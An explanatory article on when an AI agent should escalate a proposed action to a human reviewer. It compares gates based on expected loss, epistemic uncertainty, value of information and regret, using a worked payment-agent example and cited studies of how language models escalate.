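# Expected loss and epistemic uncertainty as separate triggers for escalating AI actions to a human

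## What is an escalation gate, and which two quantities can trigger it?

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf. It can send an email, change a database record or pay an invoice, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only describe how. Some of these actions go wrong, and a person who checked them first would catch some of the mistakes. An escalation gate is a rule for deciding whether to execute each action the agent proposes or bring in a human reviewer.

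The simplest escalation gates sort cases by category. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends human intervention when the agent keeps failing, for instance after several attempts to understand what a customer wants, and when the action is high-risk, such as a large refund or a payment. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, similarly tells organisations to define checkpoints where a human must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. Such rules are easy to write, but they treat every payment alike. A finer-grained gate assigns numbers to each proposed action and compares them with thresholds.

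The system proposes an action, such as paying a $10,000 invoice, and estimates the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. The gate compares a number computed from that estimate with a threshold, then either lets the payment through or sends the case to the reviewer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested language models in a simplified version of this setting. The model makes a yes-or-no prediction (will this hotel guest cancel?), estimates its chance of being right, and either implements the prediction or escalates it. Escalation always has a labour cost. Implementing costs nothing if the prediction is right and more than the labour if it is wrong.

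The rule has several names in the literature. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) calls it a "guard". Each action gets a risk score from 0 to 100, and the guard allows those below a cut-off. *LEASH* (2026) uses the term "escalation gates", but its gates pass a task from a weak agent to a stronger one, with no person involved.

### Handover and consultation

Bringing in a person can mean a handover, in which the reviewer takes over the case and decides it, or a consultation, in which the reviewer supplies information and the system then decides. A payment agent that passes an invoice to the accounts department is handing over the case. If it instead asks the department whether the supplier has changed banks, and then decides for itself whether to pay, it is consulting.

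Handing a decision to a reviewer makes sense when the reviewer's decision has a lower expected loss than the system's own, even after counting the reviewer's time as a loss. So the reviewer has to be good at the whole task. Consulting a reviewer makes sense when the answer could change what the system does and the improvement would justify the time and effort of asking, so a reviewer who is worse than the system overall can still be worth consulting.

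*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives a toy example from medical triage. There are four possible diagnoses, and two yes-or-no facts together determine which is correct. The machine sees only the first fact (e.g. from the vital signs), and the doctor uses only the second (from the patient's spoken history). Each alone can narrow the four diagnoses to two and must then guess, so each is right half the time. Handing cases back and forth doesn't help, because whoever decides is still guessing between two diagnoses. If the doctor instead tells the machine the second fact, the machine gets every case right.

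The information can even come from a source whose own answers are bad. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that follows day-to-day temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may not be worth their fee if used unchanged, but they may be well worth buying for a system that has learned to subtract the error.

When an agent working on a user's instructions is missing information, asking the user is often the natural choice, since the missing information may be what the user wants. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill through research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Claude Code already pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's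 Claude Code*.

### Expected loss and two kinds of uncertainty

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible value of something unknown, with the probabilities adding up to one. The expected loss of an action is its average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the system assigns to each. If a wrong payment loses $10,000, a correct one loses nothing, and the chance of error is 1%, the expected loss is 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. Some authors call this quantity "risk", but others use that word for the probability of failure alone.

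The probabilities may rest on a great deal of evidence or on almost none. For example, thousands of tosses have shown one coin to be fair. Another coin is visibly bent, but nobody has tossed it and nothing suggests which side it favors. The sensible probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both.

The difference appears once the coins are tossed. A prior is a probability distribution describing what someone believes before seeing the data, and a posterior is that distribution updated with the data. A reasonable prior for the bent coin is that every chance of heads from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If nine of the first ten tosses come up heads, the posterior probability of heads on the next toss is 10/12, or about 83%. The same result from the first coin would leave the estimate at about 50%.

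The fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in the outcome that would remain even if the true probabilities were known. The bent coin also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about that as about a coin toss, but a dictionary settles it. A prediction's total uncertainty includes both kinds.

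Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what the model of the situation includes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so uncertainty that had looked aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. Similarly, a payment error may seem random to an agent that sees only the invoice but be predictable to one that can also check the bank account against a register.

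Calibration, which is easy to confuse with these terms, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated system gives each of many payments a 1% chance of error, about one in a hundred of them goes wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found poor calibration in the eight language models they examined. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated, and that estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, had an average implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but only because errors in opposite directions happened to cancel. Its implied accuracy was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan decision and 27 points too high on one type of comment moderation.

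Even a well-calibrated probability can rest on little evidence. If a drawer holds bent coins, with as many biased towards heads as towards tails, someone who answers "50%" for each coin before its first toss is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which way any particular coin is biased.

### A payment agent with two kinds of payment

Suppose a payment agent loses $10,000 whenever it makes a wrong payment. It can instead hand any payment to a person, who checks it and makes it. This manual route is safe and costs $150.

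The agent has paid 1,000 monthly invoices from regular suppliers, and 10 of those payments were wrong. Now it gets a request to deposit money into a foreign escrow account. It has no past cases of this type of payment, only a vague prior.

A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a probability distribution over an unknown rate between 0 and 1, with mean a/(a + b). When the rate is an error rate, a and b act like counts of errors and correct cases. Each new error adds 1 to a, each new correct case adds 1 to b, and the distribution generally narrows as a + b grows.

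For the familiar type, the posterior is Beta(10, 990), leaving out the agent's initial prior, which has little effect after 1,000 cases. For the unfamiliar type, the prior is Beta(0.1, 9.9), which carries about as much weight as ten past cases. Both distributions have a mean error rate of 1%, so each payment has an expected loss of $100, less than the $150 for the manual route.

The two distributions share a mean of 1% but differ greatly in spread. The error rate for the familiar type almost certainly lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%. For escrow deposits, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true rate is below 0.1%, and about a 6% chance that it is above 5%. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is 0.3 percentage points for the familiar type and 3 for escrow deposits. It can serve here as the measure of epistemic uncertainty, although real systems often have to estimate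 that quantity less directly. The spread does not affect the expected loss, which depends only on the mean.

### The two-trigger rule

A gate with two triggers needs two thresholds: the loss threshold λ, in dollars here, and the uncertainty threshold τ, in percentage points of error rate. The rule is:

Escalate if the estimated expected loss exceeds λ OR the epistemic uncertainty exceeds τ. Otherwise execute.

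In this example, λ is $150, the price of the manual route, and τ is 1 percentage point, chosen only for illustration. Two more payment types complete the four combinations. Handwritten invoices have produced 30 errors in 1,000 cases. Payments to an account that a supplier has just changed by email are new to the agent, and its prior for them is a more pessimistic Beta(0.5, 9.5).

| Payment | Past cases | Mean error rate | Expected loss | Epistemic uncertainty | Result |
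|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular supplier's invoice | 1,000 | 1% | $100 (low) | 0.3 points (low) | Execute |
| Handwritten invoice | 1,000 | 3% | $300 (high) | 0.5 points (low) | Escalate: loss |
| Foreign escrow deposit | none | 1% | $100 (low) | 3 points (high) | Escalate: uncertainty |
| Account changed by email | none | 5% | $500 (high) | 6.6 points (high) | Escalate: both |

The agent has plenty of experience with handwritten invoices, and it shows that they go wrong too often. The escrow deposit is the only one of the four that the two-trigger gate stops but a gate with λ alone would let through. τ applies to the error rate regardless of the amount at stake, so it would also stop a $20 escrow deposit.

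Robotics has had a rule of this form for some years. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot passes control to a human supervisor if its situation is novel beyond one threshold or risky beyond another, where "risky" means that the robot is unlikely to complete the task. The paper's example of a situation that demands precision but need not be novel is moving an eating utensil close to someone's mouth. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses a gate that accepts a robot's proposed movement only if the scene looks familiar enough and the "action risk" is low enough, and a run of rejections puts the operator in control. Both rules have the same structure as the escalation gate, but their quantities correspond less closely to expected loss and epistemic uncertainty. Action risk in *AutoIntervene* measures how far the movement departs from recorded movements in similar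 scenes, which is not an expected loss.

The second trigger is independent of the first in the sense that it can fire whatever the value of the first. The two numbers can still come from the same model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "separated" rejectors, which share no information with the predictor they guard, from "dependent" ones, which use its output. A two-trigger gate can be built either way. The numbers can also be statistically related, and in practice unfamiliar cases may well tend to be dangerous too.

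In the payment example, the expected loss comes from the mean of a Beta distribution and the epistemic uncertainty comes from the spread of the same distribution. Even so, one can change while the other stays the same. If the agent made 1,000 more escrow deposits and got 10 of them wrong, the expected loss of the next one would still be $100, but the epistemic uncertainty would have fallen from 3 percentage points to 0.3.

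## How does a gate work if it looks only at expected loss?

A gate with only the loss threshold λ weighs two costs: what the system expects to lose by executing the action, and what a handover costs. Let c be the cost of a handover, w the cost of a wrong action, and p the system's probability that the action is right. A right action costs nothing, and for now the reviewer never makes a mistake. Executing has an expected loss of (1 − p)w. A handover costs c whatever happens. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

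(1 − p)w > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/w.

So the best value of λ is simply c, and 1 − c/w is the same threshold expressed as a probability.

For the payment agent, c is $150 and w is $10,000, so the cut-off is 1 − 0.015 = 98.5%. Invoices from regular suppliers and foreign escrow deposits both have a 99% chance of being right. The gate executes both, and by the agent's estimate each costs $50 less than a handover would. Handwritten invoices are right only 97% of the time, so they go to the reviewer. The cut-off rises with the loss from an error. If a wrong payment lost $50,000, the cut-off would be 99.7%, and the gate would send the regular invoices and the escrow deposits to the reviewer too.

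### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived this rule in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. A classifier with a "reject option" can decline to classify an input. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule, if an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the classifier should reject an input whenever the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. The exact probability often doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example that if c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

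Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, use the two-class version to allocate human review. Cases with a very high or very low probability go through automatically, and those in between go to a person. If all errors are equally bad and the review budget is fixed, the best policy is to review the cases closest to 50%. Under that policy, the fair coin and the untossed bent coin would be first in line for review, while the escrow deposit, at 99%, would be near the end with the regular invoices.

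Muric and Minton assume perfect calibration, and Chow's proof takes the true probabilities as known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. In that situation, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer a threshold based on the classifier's observed true and false positive rates. But measuring those rates requires past cases, and the payment agent has none for escrow deposits.

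### Total uncertainty as the trigger

A Bayesian gate doesn't treat the probabilities as known. It averages over all the values they might have, weighted by the posterior. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, set out the rule: choose the prediction with the lowest posterior expected loss, and reject if even that loss exceeds the cost of rejection. They call this loss the total uncertainty, T, and split it into two parts:

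T = A + E.

A is the aleatoric part, the loss that would remain on average for a predictor that knew the true probabilities. E is the epistemic part, the extra loss from not knowing them. (Franc and Paplham's own proposal is a gate on E alone, which they define as regret.)

A gate on T doesn't stop the escrow deposit, even though T includes the epistemic part. The posterior expected loss of a payment depends only on the mean error rate, so it is $100 for both types.

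The two payment types have the same total uncertainty, but it splits differently into epistemic and aleatoric parts. If a wrong payment scores 1 and a right one scores 0, and loss is the squared error of the forecast, then total uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, which is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for both types. The epistemic part is the variance of the error rate itself. It makes up about 0.1% of the total for regular invoices and 9% for escrow deposits. The aleatoric part makes up the rest.

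Total uncertainty does rise when evidence is thin in other settings. In Franc and Paplham's running example, a model fits a straight line to ten data points, and the variance of its predictions grows with distance from the data. A gate on total uncertainty therefore rejects inputs far enough from the data. This works because a numeric prediction can be wrong by any amount, and squared loss penalises large errors heavily. A payment can only be right or wrong, so thin evidence raises its expected loss only by raising the mean error rate.

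How readily the gate escalates an unfamiliar payment therefore depends on the prior. If the agent had started by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the mean error rate for escrow deposits would be 50%, the expected loss would be $5,000, and the gate would escalate. The prior in the example is optimistic, so the gate allows the payment.

### Do language models follow the rule?

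DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived the same cut-off, 1 − c/w, and tested whether language models behave as if they used it. They gave eight models from four families decisions with recorded human answers: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. They used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars as a robustness check.

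Most prompts included an accuracy signal, a sentence reporting how well a simple decision tree predicts cases of that kind, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this signal to see how the escalation rate changed with accuracy.

Every model escalated less as accuracy rose. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and called the accuracy at which it crossed 50% the model's implicit threshold. With no costs stated, no threshold is correct, but each threshold p implies a cost ratio of w/c = 1/(1 − p), because p = 1 − c/w.

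| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, relative to escalating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right, which no cost ratio justifies. These models are older than today's leading ones, so the spread in thresholds matters more than the individual figures. Model size didn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a much higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

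The models' overconfidence is a separate problem. To measure it, the researchers removed the signal and found the accuracy on each model's earlier curve that matched its new escalation rate. They treated this accuracy as the model's self-estimate. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, yet was among the models that escalated most. A constant bias in the self-estimate shifts the effective cut-off by the same amount. If the payment agent overestimated its accuracy by one percentage point, it would execute payments that were only 97.5% likely to be right, with an expected loss of $250, compared with $150 for a handover.

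The researchers then told the models that a wrong answer carries four times the loss of escalating, which puts the cut-off at 75%, and measured how often their decisions followed that rule. Qwen3.5-9B followed it 62% of the time at baseline. Stating the losses raised that to 64%, extended reasoning left it at 62%, and the two together raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini started at 65% and reached 76% with the losses stated, 73% with extended reasoning and 87% with both. The paper's summary that stating the losses alone has no effect fits Qwen but not GPT-5-mini. The runs with reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition.

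Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to read the accuracy from the signal, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice 100% of the time in nearly every test, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well it did, because at extreme cost ratios almost any guess gives the right decision. If an error costs 20 times as much as escalating, the gate should escalate whenever accuracy is below 95%, so guesses of 75% and 85% both lead to escalation. At a ratio of four, where the guess matters, the score was between 48% and 68%.

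A gate that receives only the number 80% would treat the made-up figure exactly like one based on thousands of loan records. Even the genuine signals are incomplete, since the sentence about credit scores gives a percentage but not the number of applications it is based on. A single confidence number also doesn't show how much one more piece of information might change it.

### When the helper can also be wrong

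Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the expected cost of a handover is c + (1 − q)w, and escalating is cheaper when p < q − c/w. If the accounts department got only 98% of payments right, the cut-off would fall from 98.5% to 96.5%, and the agent would process the handwritten invoices itself.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this threshold while a language model is still writing its answer. The helper is a stronger model rather than a person. A statistical model, fitted to past answers of known correctness, repeatedly estimates the probability that the finished answer will be right. It uses signals such as how evenly the language model spreads its probability over possible next tokens (words or parts of words). At the last token, the system escalates if the estimate is below q − c/w. Before then, the simplest version of the rule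 accounts for the cost of finishing the answer by adding the cost of the remaining tokens, divided by w, to the threshold.

The simplest version ignores the chance that a few more tokens will resolve the uncertainty. In a simulation with w = 1, c = 0.15 and q = 0.9, the threshold was 0.828 at the first token and 0.75 at the last. The smaller model's initial chance of success was only 0.60, so the rule gave up on 62% of queries at the first token. The optimal policy, which Shaikh computed backwards from the last token, kept the threshold below 0.1 until the end and had a lower cost and higher accuracy.

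Shaikh also simulated failures that produce the same signals as successes. As these rose from zero to 30% of all failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the system needed to escalate more.

A small coding model alone solved 62.3% of 257 real programming tasks. Escalating 37% of the tasks to a larger model partway through, at a constant threshold, raised the success rate to 74.7%. The larger model could solve 80.9% of all the tasks, but only 54 of the 97 that the small model failed. A gate that used 80.9% for q on every task would overestimate what escalation gains on the hard tasks.

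Research on learning to defer addresses this by comparing the system's error with the reviewer's on the same case. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel gave the original formulation in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag found the first practical training objective whose minimum also minimises the errors of system and reviewer together. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, write the rule as: defer when

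P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x).

Here x is the case, y is the correct answer and m is the reviewer's answer. The left side is the probability that the reviewer is right on this case, and the right side is the probability that the system's best answer is right. Mou and colleagues let the left side change over time because reviewers get tired.

Other recent versions add costs or more experts. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the system defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than a cost c. If every error has the same loss, the threshold is again q − c/w. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares the system with whichever of several experts is most likely to be right on the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a fee for each expert and for any extra information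 bought for that expert, then picks the combination of expert and information with the lowest expected cost.

All these rules compare averages. If nobody has recorded how well reviewers handle escrow deposits, q is another estimate based on little evidence, but the formula gives it the same weight as a well-supported one.

The loss from a handover can vary as well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models experts who are always right but work through a queue. The cut-off is still 1 − c/w, but c now includes the expected loss from the extra waiting, so the cut-off depends on the current queue length. The system also has to learn how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence, which it can do only from answers that an expert reviews. If an early estimate is too high, the system stops escalating at that level and never receives the reviews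 that would correct the estimate.

Saketos and colleagues therefore replace the best estimate of accuracy with a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. With no reviews, the bound is zero, and the case goes to the experts if the queue has room and a review costs less than an error. A payment gate built this way would need only one threshold to escalate the first escrow deposit, because the number it compares with that threshold already depends on the amount of evidence.

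## Why ask a person when the expected loss is already low?

Paying the escrow deposit has an expected loss of $100, and asking a person costs $150, so the agent should pay without asking. A Bayesian can argue that the agent's inexperience is no reason to ask, because the $100 is already an average over every error rate the agent thinks possible, and a second trigger would count the same ignorance twice. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing the action with the lowest expected loss as a principled way to decide.

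The algebra is short. With w and c still the costs of a wrong payment and a handover, and θ the unknown error rate, the expected loss of executing is

E[wθ] = w × E[θ].

Handing an action to a person costs c whatever θ is, so the decision to escalate depends only on the posterior mean of θ. A trigger based on the posterior's spread changes that decision only when the expected loss, w × E[θ], is below c. By the agent's estimate, each of these extra escalations costs c − w × E[θ] more than it saves. For escrow deposits, the difference is $50.

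The possibility of reviewer error doesn't justify a separate trigger for epistemic uncertainty. If the reviewer's error rate φ is unknown, the expected loss from a handover is c + w × E[φ], which again depends on φ only through its mean.

This argument is correct for a single payment that the agent can only execute or hand over to a person. It does not cover a third option, gathering more information first, or what the agent might learn for later payments.

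### What an answer is worth before deciding

The value of information is the expected reduction in loss from learning something before deciding. In symbols, where L(a) is the loss of action a:

value = min E[L(a)] − E[ min E[L(a) | answer] ].

Each "min" picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The first term is the expected loss of the best action on present knowledge. The second is the expected loss of the best action once the answer is known, averaged over the possible answers. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) credits the idea to the decision theorist Ronald Howard. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) uses a version that also subtracts a penalty for asking, and notes that the result can't be positive if the answer would leave the agent's beliefs, its permissions and the value of its later actions unchanged.

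Suppose a specialist in the accounts department knows the true error rate for each type of payment, but not whether any particular payment is wrong. At an error rate of 1.5%, the expected loss equals the $150 cost of a handover. An agent that learns the rate will therefore execute the payment if the rate is below 1.5% and hand it over if the rate is higher.

For escrow deposits, the prior Beta(0.1, 9.9) gives an 85.4% chance that the rate is below 1.5%, in which case the agent pays, as it would have without asking. If the rate is above 1.5%, which has a 14.6% chance, the expected loss averages about $612 per payment, so switching to the manual route saves $462. The answer is therefore worth 14.6% of $462, or about $67.

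For regular invoices, there is a 6.9% chance that the rate is above 1.5%, and if so, it is probably only slightly above. The expected loss in that range averages $169, so switching saves an average of $19, which makes the answer worth $1.33.

If the specialist charges $20 for an answer, the agent should ask about the escrow deposit. Its expected loss falls from $100 to about $33, or $53 with the fee. Asking about a regular invoice would raise the total from $100 to about $119. Both payments have the same expected loss, yet a consultation pays for only one of them, because the value of the answer depends on how much of the posterior lies beyond the point where the decision changes, and how far beyond. When the agent's default is to execute, the formula simplifies to

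value = E[ max(wθ − c, 0) ].

A wider posterior with the same mean can only raise this average or leave it unchanged. (Here "wider" means that each possible rate has been spread out around its old value. A larger standard deviation alone doesn't guarantee it.)

A wide posterior makes it more valuable to learn the error rate, but it doesn't make it more valuable to check an individual payment. Suppose the specialist could instead look at each payment and say whether it is wrong. The agent would then hand over only the 1% of payments that are wrong, at $150 each, and its expected loss per payment would fall from $100 to $1.50. The check is therefore worth $98.50 for both types of payment.

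The robot in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* is in the second position. After a failure, it either carries out the repair that matches its diagnosis or first asks a person one question about what went wrong. Any repair adds 1 to the loss, a wrong repair adds 10 more, and asking adds 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The threshold is 59% accuracy, where the two expected losses are equal. If asking adds only 1, the threshold rises to 82%. If asking adds 6, it falls to 24%, and if asking adds 10, the robot should never ask. The rule is a value-of-information calculation, but it uses only one probability from the robot's beliefs, the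 probability that its diagnosis is right.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same comparison to assistants facing ambiguous requests. Its system asks only if the net value of asking exceeds the value of acting at once. The paper compares this system with a variant that picks questions by expected information gain, or how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty.

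These two criteria can give very different results. For example, a gate with the threshold τ would stop the $20 escrow deposit. Learning the error rate would remove exactly as much uncertainty there as it does for the $10,000 deposit, but it would be worth nothing because no error rate could justify spending $150 to protect $20.

A value-of-information rule also sets its threshold directly from the burden of asking. In *Value of Information* (2026), which is about when agents should question their users, one rival method keeps asking until the model's stated confidence passes a fixed level. The researchers have to retune that level by hand whenever the task or the burden of asking changes.

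### When the answer helps with later cases

If the specialist's answer holds for the next ten escrow deposits, and the agent would otherwise learn nothing, the answer is worth ten times as much, about $672. For regular invoices, a $20 answer pays for itself once it covers more than about 15 payments, and an agent that handles invoices every month might well make that many. So the conclusion that only the escrow deposit justifies a consultation applies when the answer is used for just one payment.

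The agent can also learn from a handover if the reviewer reports whether the proposed payment would have been wrong. If the first escrow deposit turns out to be an error, the agent's belief about its error rate changes from Beta(0.1, 9.9) to Beta(1.1, 9.9). The mean error rate rises to 10% and the expected loss to $1,000, so the agent hands over all later deposits and saves $850 on each, on average. The first deposit has a 1% chance of being an error, so the report is worth $8.50 for every later deposit. A correct first deposit lowers the mean to 0.9% and leaves the agent's decision unchanged. For regular invoices, one more error would raise the mean only from 1.0% to 1.1%. The agent would keep paying them itself, so the report is worth nothing for the next payment.

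A handover costs $50 more than executing. Handing over the first escrow deposit is therefore better than executing every deposit if at least six more will follow. This is a fully Bayesian reason to escalate an unfamiliar action with a low expected loss, even at the ordinary price of a handover.

An agent doesn't need to escalate to learn something it would find out anyway. If wrong payments are soon discovered, the agent can learn the same thing for $50 less by executing the first deposit. Escalating to learn makes most sense when mistakes in executed actions stay hidden, or are discovered only after many more have gone through. This is true of the queue that Saketos and colleagues studied, because their system learns its accuracy only from answers that an expert reviews.

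How much an answer helps later also differs from how unsure the system is about the present case. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested this on images that many people had labelled. They treated the spread of human labels as the true probabilities, which let them calculate the model's regret on each image, i.e. its extra loss from not knowing those probabilities. They then used regret to choose which images to label next. On real-world image datasets, this did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. On photographs labelled by apparent age, it did 2.8% to 7.5% better than random. In both settings, choosing by standard scores, such as the entropy of the model's own prediction (a measure of total uncertainty), generally produced more useful labels than choosing by regret.

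This happens because a new label changes the retrained model's predictions on many other images. If an image resembles nothing else the model will ever process, labeling it helps with that image alone, even if the model is badly wrong about it. For the payment agent, the equivalent would be a single escrow deposit for a deal that will never recur.

### A gate on regret

Franc and Paplham's epistemic reject option turns regret into a gate. They replace the usual goal of minimising expected loss with that of minimising expected regret. Let H be the prediction that the system makes from its data and h(θ) the best prediction for someone who knew the true probabilities. If the system makes a prediction and the outcome is y, it incurs

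loss(H, y) − loss(h(θ), y).

A predictor that rejects a case incurs a fixed penalty δ. Franc and Paplham prove that the best policy is to use the ordinary Bayesian prediction and reject the case exactly when that prediction's expected regret, E, exceeds δ.

The proof first holds fixed the set of cases on which the system predicts. The term with h(θ) doesn't depend on what the system predicts, so minimising regret on those cases is the same as minimising expected loss, which the Bayesian prediction does. The proof then compares the two options in each case. Predicting incurs an average penalty of E and rejecting incurs a penalty of δ, so the system should choose the option with the smaller penalty.

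The gate can ignore the aleatoric part of the loss, A, when escalation wouldn't remove it, even though the user still bears it. Suppose a reviewer knows the true probabilities but can't predict the outcome, and charges a fee of δ. The expected loss is A + δ if the system escalates and A + E if it doesn't, so it should escalate when E > δ. The regret gate is therefore an expected-loss gate for this kind of reviewer. If the reviewer prevents the loss altogether, as the payment agent's manual route does, escalation also avoids A, and the gate should use the total, T = A + E.

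What counts as epistemic uncertainty depends on the loss. In Franc and Paplham's formulas, x is the case, D is the data, and p(y | x, D) is the system's probability for outcome y after averaging over θ.

| Loss | Total uncertainty, T | Epistemic uncertainty, E |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Variance of y given x and D | Variance, over the posterior for θ, of the mean of y |
| 0/1 (any error costs 1) | 1 − max p(y \| x, D) | E[max p(y \| x, θ)] − max p(y \| x, D) |

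The escrow deposit shows how much these measures can differ. With squared error, as before, E is 9% of the total. With 0/1 loss, where the system forecasts only "right" or "wrong", E is almost exactly zero, because "right" is the best forecast unless the true error rate is above 50%, and the prior makes that almost impossible. For the real decision, where the agent either executes, at a cost of $10,000 per error, or hands over, at a cost of $150, E is $67.

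That last figure equals the value of information from earlier, because the regret of not knowing the error rate is exactly what the agent would save by learning it. With δ set to the $20 consultation fee, a regret gate therefore escalates the escrow deposit to a human but not the regular invoice.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data. In each of 3,000 trials, they drew a random cubic curve and gave the system noisy points from it, with noise that increased from left to right across nearly the whole input range. They compared gates on E, on T, and on an estimate that ignores epistemic uncertainty, and measured the average regret on accepted cases across all possible thresholds. The gate on E had the lowest regret at every training set size. With few data points, the gate on T was nearly as good, because almost all of the difference in uncertainty between cases was epistemic.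 As the data grew, the gate on T became more like the one that ignores epistemic uncertainty. It kept rejecting the noisy inputs, even though the system's predictions for them were by then almost as good as possible.

The test favoured the new rule. It scored regret, which the rule minimises according to the theorem, and it used a correctly specified model, with the right cubic form for the curve and the right noise level at each point. When data were scarce, which is when a second trigger is supposed to matter, the two gates hardly differed. The regret gate's advantage came from no longer sending the reviewer cases that nobody could predict. That saves the reviewer time, but it is not the same as catching dangerous unfamiliar cases that a gate on T would miss.

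### Two budgets, one threshold

An organisation might want to limit both quantities, keeping the average loss on executed actions under one budget and the average regret under another, while escalating as little as possible. That sounds like a job for a gate with two triggers. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best gate has only one. It escalates when

(1 − v) × A + v × E > t,

where the weight v is between ½ and 1 and both v and t depend on the budgets. At v = ½ this is a gate on total uncertainty, and at v = 1 it is a gate on regret alone.

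A weighted sum is a better rule than two separate thresholds because the budgets apply to averages. A case with slightly too much epistemic uncertainty but almost no aleatoric uncertainty may be worth accepting, since cases with less regret can make up for it. The two-trigger rule would always escalate that case. Two separate thresholds would be right if each action had to satisfy both limits, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the averages within budget.

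The theorem uses the true values of A and E, but a real system has only estimates. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They ranked the methods once by how well each would serve a gate meant to reduce total loss, and again for a gate meant to reduce regret. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96 because the images with high total loss were nearly always the ones with high regret, so the choice of gate makes little difference on such data.

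On two other datasets the true quantities clearly diverged, so separate estimates could have helped, but they helped little. For the median method, the best weighted sum of the two estimates came only 4% closer to the ideal trade-offs than the best single estimate on one dataset, and 9% closer on the other. Labeling images is very different from making payments, but this is direct evidence that a benefit proved for the true quantities can mostly disappear with current estimates.

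### Is the split itself sound?

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the field should stop relying on the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They show that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four things: the uncertainty left in a model's predictions after unlimited data, the randomness in its training data, the randomness in the data used to evaluate it, and the model's current estimate of the noise. These can all differ. For example, a payment agent trained on one company's tidy invoices and deployed at a company with messy ones would have a different figure for each.

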